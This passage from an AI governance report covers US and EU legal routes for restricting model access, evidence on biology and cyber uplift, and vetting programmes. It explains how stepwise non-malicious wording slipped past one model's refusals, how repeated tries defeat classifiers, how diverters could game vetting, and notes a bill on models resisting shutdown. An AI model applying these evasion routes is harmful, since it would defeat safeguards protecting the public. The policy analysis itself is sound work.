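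Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials". That phrase comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The president cannot use the act to restrict such materials. According to Harvard Law Review, this limit would make the act an even weaker basis for the June restriction than export law.

The case ended without a ruling because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July). Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing. The government also kept its legal theory. According to Axios, the letter that partly restored Mythos 5 still described access as export, reexport or transfer. The department could send another company the same kind of letter.

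Three bills in Congress bear on the question, and none had become law by the start of December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in January will lapse.

The most relevant bill is the Remote Access Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, which BIS currently doesn't treat as an export. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Critics of the June letter argue that Congress wouldn't need the bill if BIS already had this power. The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but not proof, because they sometimes write bills to settle a doubt. The act might not settle the question for AI models anyway, since BIS would still have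 to show that a model is a controlled item.

In July, while the Senate was considering the bill, The Blaze's opinion article *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) objected to its breadth. It argues that the case for a licence grows stronger the more a transaction transfers lasting capability, so model weights deserve stricter treatment than a monitored service. By December, lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

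BIS has restricted remote computing without calling it an export. Its interim rule of 16 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The licence applies to the shipment of hardware, which is an ordinary export. This approach is harder to apply to hosted AI models, because the developer may run them entirely on computers in the United States.

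Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would expand safety incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. The provisions described would not let the government choose who receives a model.

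Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). The Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from restricting some users to a full shutdown.

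The incidents that would trigger an order mostly involve a model escaping human control, for example by resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. An attack on a company by a user who jailbreaks a model might not qualify. The act would therefore provide a clear power to end access in an emergency, but it would not set out a procedure for deciding who should have access.

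### Other legal routes

The department could stay within export law and publish its rule. Mayer Brown suggests using control-list category 0Y521, which temporarily holds items that BIS has not yet classified elsewhere. BIS would first have to identify the technical features that make a model worrying. Every developer could then check whether its model had them, which would address the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic. The objection about hosted access would remain, because listing a model doesn't make prompting it an export.

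A new statute could cover access directly, including access by Americans, which export law mostly does not restrict. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the government would need a new statute for any general approval scheme. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

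Such a statute would also have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher draw on *Bernstein*, a case from the 1990s about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech, but the appeals judges declined to extend that to object code, and the decision isn't binding on other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably doesn't protect model weights, though it probably protects text people create with a model. They expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releasing models if its procedures are fair. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

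A developer can set its own conditions without any of these powers, by writing them into its contracts, refusing customers and closing accounts. But it is hard to know who the customer is. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the June dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, and presumes that the company was trying to comply with the directive. With that information, a developer might be able to cut off only the users whom an order covers. Contract terms bind only the parties, so they are little help once weights have leaked to someone who never agreed to them.

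The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale "systemic" risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and require access through the hosted service or by other technical means, including source code.

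These articles give the Commission a legal right to examine the model, whereas the US government obtained such access in 2026 only through voluntary cooperation. They don't let the Commission delay a release until its examination is finished. Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act has no procedure for vetting individual recipients.

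### Who can contest a refusal

The right to object varies a great deal between these routes.

| Route | Who can object | How |
|---|---|---|
| BIS letter or refused licence | The exporter, or someone else whom the action directly harms | Appeal to the head of BIS; narrow claims in federal court |
| Published 0Y521 control | A developer that BIS refuses a licence | The same appeal and the same narrow claims |
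| New US statute | Anyone harmed by the final decision, unless Congress says otherwise | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it |
| Developer's contract terms | A customer whose contract promises access | A claim for breach of contract |
| EU AI Act | The developer that receives a binding Commission decision | A hearing, then a case in the EU's General Court |

The appeal within BIS looks weak in a case like Anthropic's. The head of BIS would decide it, and in June that was Kessler, who defended the letter before Congress and whose superior had signed it. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act also excludes the ordinary court review of whether an agency had good reasons for its decision. A company could still claim that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory authority, but the second kind of claim is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals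 court in Washington rejected a claim of the second kind from a Chinese textile maker that sought an injunction against its listing on a BIS blacklist.

A recipient is in a worse position than a developer. The developer applies for the licence, so a foreign company that wants the model may never see the reasons for a refusal. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it sued the government, not Anthropic. Someone a developer turns away before they have signed a contract will usually have no claim.

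National-security cases are unpredictable even with a full court review. In a separate dispute under different laws, two courts considered the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

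## Assessing what a model would add

A gatekeeper needs a reason to refuse access, whatever law it relies on, and the usual reason is that the model would make someone better at causing harm. The size of that improvement is the uplift, *p₁* − *p₀* in the risk formula. To estimate it, an assessor names a harmful task and a type of user, works out what that user could do without the model, and compares this with the results of testing the model. Someone then has to decide how much uplift justifies refusing access.

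### Choosing a task, a user and a baseline

The assessor needs a specific task with a result that others can check, such as taking control of a simulated company network, because "helping with biological weapons" is too vague to test. In biology, the task also has to be a harmless substitute for the actual work. It should cover as much of the harmful project as possible, because someone who completes nine stages and fails at the tenth has done no damage.

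How much a model adds can depend on the user's expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, while beginners may not know that an answer is wrong. A test on beginners can therefore miss help that a trained team would get. In cyber, the user's expertise may barely matter, since someone can give a model a goal and leave it to work alone.

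The baseline is whatever that user would still have after a refusal. By 2026 that includes other AI models, some of which anyone can download, as well as search engines and ordinary hacking tools.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

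For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that imitate how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

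Other results tended to favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of completing a task or more than doubled it.

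The risk formula requires a difference, but the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Assuming the internet group's 6.6% is exact, this is a gain of about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9.

None of this settles whether newer models help beginners. The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

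The models are also old now. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. The participants weren't skilled users of AI either. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

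Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be outside it. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than combining them into one project. These conditions inflate the success rates in both groups, though not necessarily the gap between them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

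The trial also has the wrong baseline for a decision made today. Its internet group had no AI, so the trial estimates what mid-2025 models added to internet access alone. A trial of a new model in late 2026 should give its control group the best model that anyone can already download.

Even so, the trial shows that assessments that are easier to run, such as written tests, can overstate how much a model would help. Leading models beat experts on written tests of biology, and an assessor who relied on those tests would have expected participants to get far more help than they did.

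### Attacks on simulated networks

The cyber evidence mostly comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and directs models to break into them. Its range The Last Ones takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

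That network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone gave it access to the network. The model's performance kept improving up to the computing limit AISI set, so a tester who allowed more computing might have got a higher score.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

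This network was easier to attack than it sounds. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats, including that no human or AI team responded to the attack and that AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might do better with a larger budget or a person guiding them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

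A model's score on a cyber range does not by itself measure uplift. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, which an assessor can get by running the best alternative to the model on the same range.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the results needed to estimate uplift on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, had announced that it would publish the weights in late July. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most capable closed models available to the public finished it in 6 and 7. For an attacker whose best alternative is Kimi K3, the uplift from the better of those two is about 60 percentage points (70% − 10%).

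That is far larger than anything in the biology trial, but it is based on ten attempts per model against one weakly defended network. The strongest models also did better in another test from the same assessment, in which testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that let it run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

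### Testing with and without safeguards

In the biology trial, on Zero Energy and in the July comparison, the closed models ran without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face. Such results suit a decision about the weights, but for hosted access they give only an upper limit on what the model would add, so the assessor must also test the product that customers use.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tests capabilities and safeguards separately. CAISI measured the capabilities of US models with system-level safeguards off, then measured the safeguards on the publicly available versions. The models still had their refusal training during the capability tests, so the scores may understate what someone with the weights could do after removing the refusals.

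The wording of a test can strongly affect its result. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. A tester who used only openly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards were strong.

If *s* is the chance that the safeguards hold throughout an attempt, and a blocked user falls back on the best alternative, then the uplift from hosted access is roughly

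(1 − *s*) × (*p₁* − *p₀*),

where *p₁* is the chance of success without safeguards. In the example above, safeguards that held 90% of the time would cut the uplift from 60 points to 6.

*s* has to describe a whole attempt, not a single request, so the share of requests that a classifier blocks is the wrong value for it. If a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and a user needs only one to get through, the user has a 63% chance of success after 100 independent tries. Real tries aren't independent, and a provider can ban the account long before the hundredth.

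### Deciding how much uplift is too much

Developers with millions of users can't estimate uplift for each user. The leading companies instead define capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical for several kinds of risk, including cybersecurity.

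| Threshold | Who the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic |
| Anthropic CB-2 | More capable groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | Make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
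| OpenAI High (biology and chemistry) | People with a basic relevant background | Create known threats |
| OpenAI Critical (biology and chemistry) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or automate the whole production of a regulated or novel biological one |
| OpenAI High (cyber) | Attackers generally | Automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
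| OpenAI Critical (cyber) | Nobody need be involved beyond setting the goal | Break into many hardened critical systems through unknown flaws, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |

The two companies' lower thresholds for biology are nearly the same. The upper ones differ more, because a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by automating production of an existing threat, which would not by itself meet CB-2. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

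None of these thresholds contains a number. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" and OpenAI whether its assistance is "meaningful", so an assessor who knew that a model multiplied success by exactly 1.42 still couldn't say whether it had crossed either line. The cyber levels leave just as much to judgement. On Zero Energy, a simulated network without defenders, AISI gave the models only a goal, and they devised new techniques to reach it. This sounds a lot like OpenAI's Critical level, but someone has to decide whether such a network counts as a hardened target.

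OpenAI's High level for biology is also unusual in comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the standard from weakening as newer models become available for comparison. But an access decision depends on what the model would add to what a rejected applicant can download, and a model rated High could add nothing to that.

A threshold for access should also depend on the recipient. Rearranging the risk formula gives the largest uplift that a gatekeeper can accept:

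**maximum uplift = acceptable added damage ÷ (*q* × *H*)**

Suppose a gatekeeper will accept $100,000 of expected added damage from one applicant, and a successful attack would cost $500 million. If the applicant has a 1% chance of misusing or leaking its access, the gatekeeper can approve a model that adds up to 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. For a secure applicant with a 0.1% chance, the limit rises to 20 points. If the chance is 20%, as it might be for a weakly protected copy of the weights, the limit falls to 0.1 points.

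Current evidence is too imprecise for limits this tight. The biology trial's interval, from −2 to +9 points, is too wide to show whether a model stays under a 2-point limit. A trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point gain at those low success rates. The calculation is more useful in cyber, where a 60-point difference would exceed the limit even for the very secure applicant.

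### How soon others will have the same capability

Uplift shrinks when the alternatives improve, and open-weight models matter most because no gatekeeper can withdraw them. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day since January, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

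Epoch thinks it may have understated how far open models lag behind closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Its measure also covers general capability, but an assessor needs to know the lag on the dangerous task.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 tests of individual skills but almost seven on long attacks against a network. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

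Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag are no lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. These organisations used different tests, so the newer numbers don't show that the gap is widening.

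An average lag may not hold for a sudden jump in ability. AISI warned that its July result didn't predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, an open model released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, could also finish The Last Ones, but it succeeded in only one attempt in ten, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview. Open developers therefore needed more than 100 days to finish it as reliably.

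The alternatives are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Open models are already good enough for some tasks. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusing someone a closed model would do little to stop them from attempting this, because they could use GLM-5.3.

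### How much time a refusal buys

A refusal therefore usually only delays a capability. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

A review before release uses up some of that time. If open models are four months behind, a 30-day review takes about a quarter of the lead and leaves defenders three months. If they are seven months behind, it takes about a seventh. Under the US executive order, the government can have the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it, so most of the defenders who need to make repairs would also wait.

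This calculation assumes that when open developers release their models doesn't depend on when closed models come out. If they rely on a closed model's answers to train their own, delaying its release delays them too, and defenders lose less of their lead to the review. The published lags don't distinguish between these two cases.

By the same arithmetic, a refusal can prevent only the harm that would occur before an equally capable open model appears. If access for a group of applicants would add $1.2 million a year in expected damage, refusing them avoids at most $400,000 when the open model appears after four months, and at most $700,000 when it appears after seven. The damage avoided is actually smaller because the alternatives improve gradually over the period. If they improve at a steady rate, it is about half as much.

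Refusing access also harms honest applicants only temporarily, because they can use the open model once it arrives. The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with it. In cybersecurity, they can repair software and take exposed systems offline, so a short delay may prevent a lot of damage, but only if they have the model or at least its findings in time.

An estimate of uplift should therefore include a date, and the assessor should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model comes out. The gatekeeper may also have no control over the models that set the baseline. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House framework reportedly does not yet cover open-source models. In that case, a US review could hold back a closed model while a developer elsewhere released the weights of a comparable one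 without any review.

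## Assessing who would receive access

A model that is too dangerous for the general public may be acceptable for a hospital's security team, because the team is less likely to misuse it or let it leak. In the risk formula this likelihood is *q*, and it has two parts. Let *m* be the chance that the recipient deliberately misuses the access or hands it to someone who will, and *l* the chance that an honest recipient loses control of it. Then

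*q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *l*.

Background checks mainly help an assessor estimate *m*, while *l* depends on the recipient's security.

### What an assessor can find out

The same seven inputs matter for a person, an organisation and a state, though the evidence differs.

| Input | Person | Organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, live photo | Legal name, address, registration number | The authority that can bind the state to a promise |
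| Ownership and control | Employer, funders | Parent companies, including indirect owners | Which ministries or armed services would control the model |
| Stated purpose | The work they want to do | A named team and project | Civil or military use |
| Past conduct | Publications, software flaws they have reported | Test reports, client references, earlier breaches | Whether it kept earlier promises about controlled goods |
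| Information security | A physical key for logging in | Managed devices, staff checks, network limits | The standards it enforces on laboratories and data centres |
| Domestic law | Laws that could force them to hand over access | The same, for the company and its owners | Penalties for misuse, and whether anyone enforces them |
| Onward transfer | No shared accounts | No resale or use for clients without approval | Controls on re-export |

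An assessor can confirm an applicant's identity with a passport, but the applicant's intentions are much harder to check. A stated purpose is easy to invent, so it is more credible when a funder or colleague confirms it.

Ownership matters because governments can direct a company through its owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from restricted countries were reaching the company's models through subsidiaries elsewhere, and that firms under the control of countries like China face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Anthropic's new rule covers any entity that companies from restricted countries own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but an owner with 49% and a friendly board could still control the company.

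Even a recipient with good intentions and respectable owners may have suppliers with weak security. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The assessor therefore has to ask about everyone who can reach the model through the recipient, as well as the people named on the application.

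### How OpenAI vets security professionals

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. Since August it has had two tiers: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs, and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses.

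An individual who wants Blue submits a government ID and goes through identity checks like those banks run on new customers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as device health, and that an outside firm, Persona, runs the verification. The applicant also needs a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region.

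Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few individuals have access as exceptions. Organisations describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. Those approved may not resell the access, build it into products or use it to serve customers.

The Red tier unlocks far more than the Blue tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models completed requests for advanced offensive help, such as getting round a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it measures whether the models comply more than whether an attack would succeed. But the results suggest that OpenAI can tolerate more mistakes about Blue applicants than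 about Red ones, at least with that generation of models.

OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor is a benefit of granting access and is unrelated to *q*. It belongs in the decision, but an assessor should record it separately. Otherwise nobody will know whether OpenAI refused an applicant for being dangerous or for having too little to contribute to cybersecurity. Applicants are unlikely to find out either, since OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a failed verification. Nor can they override the result.

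The checks can also fail because of ordinary technical faults. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed Blue access from the individuals affected and told them to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that vetting will not prevent all misuse, and says it also relies on other safeguards.

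### Anthropic's partners and its verification programme

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by choosing organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to over 40 more organisations. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

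This is a good reason to help an organisation, but it isn't evidence that helping it is safe. A telecommunications company with millions of customers also has thousands of employees, many suppliers and perhaps foreign shareholders. Anthropic required every new partner to meet its security requirements first, but didn't list them in the announcement. By August it was choosing further partners with the US government, according to SecurityWeek.

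Organisations that Anthropic has not picked can apply through a companion scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, in force since October:

| Tier | What the applicant must show | Who reviews it, and how fast | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Identity or business registration, a description of the security work, basic account security | Anthropic; target of two days | No default limit |
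| Red Team Access | Also a record of authorised testing, such as an accreditation or test reports, and stronger security, including background checks | Anthropic; target of two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Also authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and what the work requires beyond Red Team Access | Anthropic with the US government; no target | 25 |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. This lets newcomers qualify, but it is a weaker check, since a patient attacker could set up a company and wait a year.

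The evidence on information security is weaker. The organisation itself attests that it has the required controls, and Anthropic's software enforces only some of them, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its owner has switched off certain kinds of login key. The only evidence of background checks on staff is the employer's statement that it has done them.

Use of the model for or by an applicant's customers gets a separate review. A security firm can use Claude to do work for a client if the client receives only finished results and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

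Defense Access is open to individual researchers and includes the Mythos models, with tighter safeguards than the higher tiers. In June, US officials allowed only just over 100 listed institutions to use Mythos 5. By October, an independent researcher could apply for a newer Mythos model and hope for an answer in two days. Anthropic has shifted much of its reliance from a short list of recipients to safeguards matched to the applicant.

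### Access to biological tools

Vetting for biology is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is the most detailed public proposal. It covers specialised tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, and sorts them into four risk levels. A tool belongs at a higher level if someone could use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. The concern is greater if the tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms.

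| Level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | General model of many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
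| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

At every level above the lowest, hosted access calls for one step less vetting than a download, because the host keeps control of the tool.

The developer or hosting platform would check a user's email address or phone number, and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group, to establish that they are identifiable and legitimate. Before accepting a user's reason for access, it would also confirm their identity by a call or government ID and look for a link to science, such as publications. If the user wants access for a specific project, it would check grant papers or institutional support, or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Licences would forbid recipients of level 3 and 4 models from sharing them.

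Companies that make DNA to order already run similar checks on customers, and for the riskiest orders these are stricter than anything Carter and Butchello propose. The companies often ask for documents from the customer's institution and a signature from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies a design and no physical material. The distinction is fair, but someone with access to a model can keep making new designs long after a DNA order would have been used up.

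Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried most about fairness. An established university can easily produce institutional emails, publications and grants, but a new laboratory in a poor country will find this hard even if its work is just as legitimate. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest letting applicants explain unusual circumstances, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge the answers. But human review takes staff, and many academic developers have too few to keep even simple checks running for years.

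Verifying that someone is a real scientist also doesn't show that they are trustworthy. Someone with a university post and a grant who planned to cause harm would probably pass all of these checks. But the checks do stop people who can't build a convincing scientific identity, and that is probably most of the people who would seek access to cause harm.

### How often vetting will be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply for access and 20 of them intend diversion, meaning they plan to misuse the access or pass it on. The assessor catches 90% of these 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The assessor therefore refuses 67 people, of whom 18 intend diversion and 49 are honest, and grants access to two people who intend diversion.

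Almost three-quarters of the refusals are therefore mistakes, even though the assessor judges 95% of honest applicants correctly. There are simply so many honest applicants that a small error rate among them outnumbers the real cases. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all applicants who intend diversion:

| Diverters per 1,000 | Refused | Refusals that are correct | Diverters let through | Diverters among those approved |
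|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 52 | 3% | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 67 | 27% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 135 | 67% | 10 | 1.2% |

When few applicants are diverters, nearly everyone refused is honest, so the argument for light checks is strong unless the harm is extreme. When many are diverters, most refusals are right, but the approved group is still more dangerous than in the other two cases. A programme's base rate can also change, because more attackers will apply if word spreads that a tier unlocks something they badly want.

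Vetting helps a lot if deliberate diversion is the only danger. Suppose again that the gatekeeper will accept $100,000 of expected added damage from an applicant and that a successful attack would cause $500 million in damage. In the middle case, vetting lowers *m* from 2% to about 0.2%, which raises the largest acceptable uplift from 1 percentage point to about 9. But if each honest recipient also has a 1% chance of losing control of the access, vetting raises the limit only from 0.7 percentage points to 1.6. Beyond a certain point, more background checks reduce the risk less than requiring recipients to secure their systems.

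An assessor can reduce wrongful refusals by reviewing flagged applicants again before refusing them. If a second reviewer applied a fresh check with the same error rates to the 67 flagged applicants, wrongful refusals would fall from 49 to between two and three, but almost two more diverters would get through. That may be acceptable for hosted access, which the provider can end, but not for weights.

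Repeated applications favour the diverter. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps honest people who sent the wrong document. If a diverter had an independent 10% chance of approval each time, seven attempts would give a 52% chance of success. In practice the attempts aren't independent. Reviewers can compare each application with the last, but the diverter also learns what to fix and may reapply under another company's name.

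The 90% and 5% in the example are invented, and real values are hard to get. Nobody learns what a refused applicant would have done, and a careful diverter among the approved may go undetected. A programme could measure part of its catch rate by hiring people to apply with false identities and counting how many it approves, but the base rate would remain a guess. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures in its programme rules for applications, refusals or later misuse, so outsiders can't quantify either company's vetting.

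### Screening by nationality

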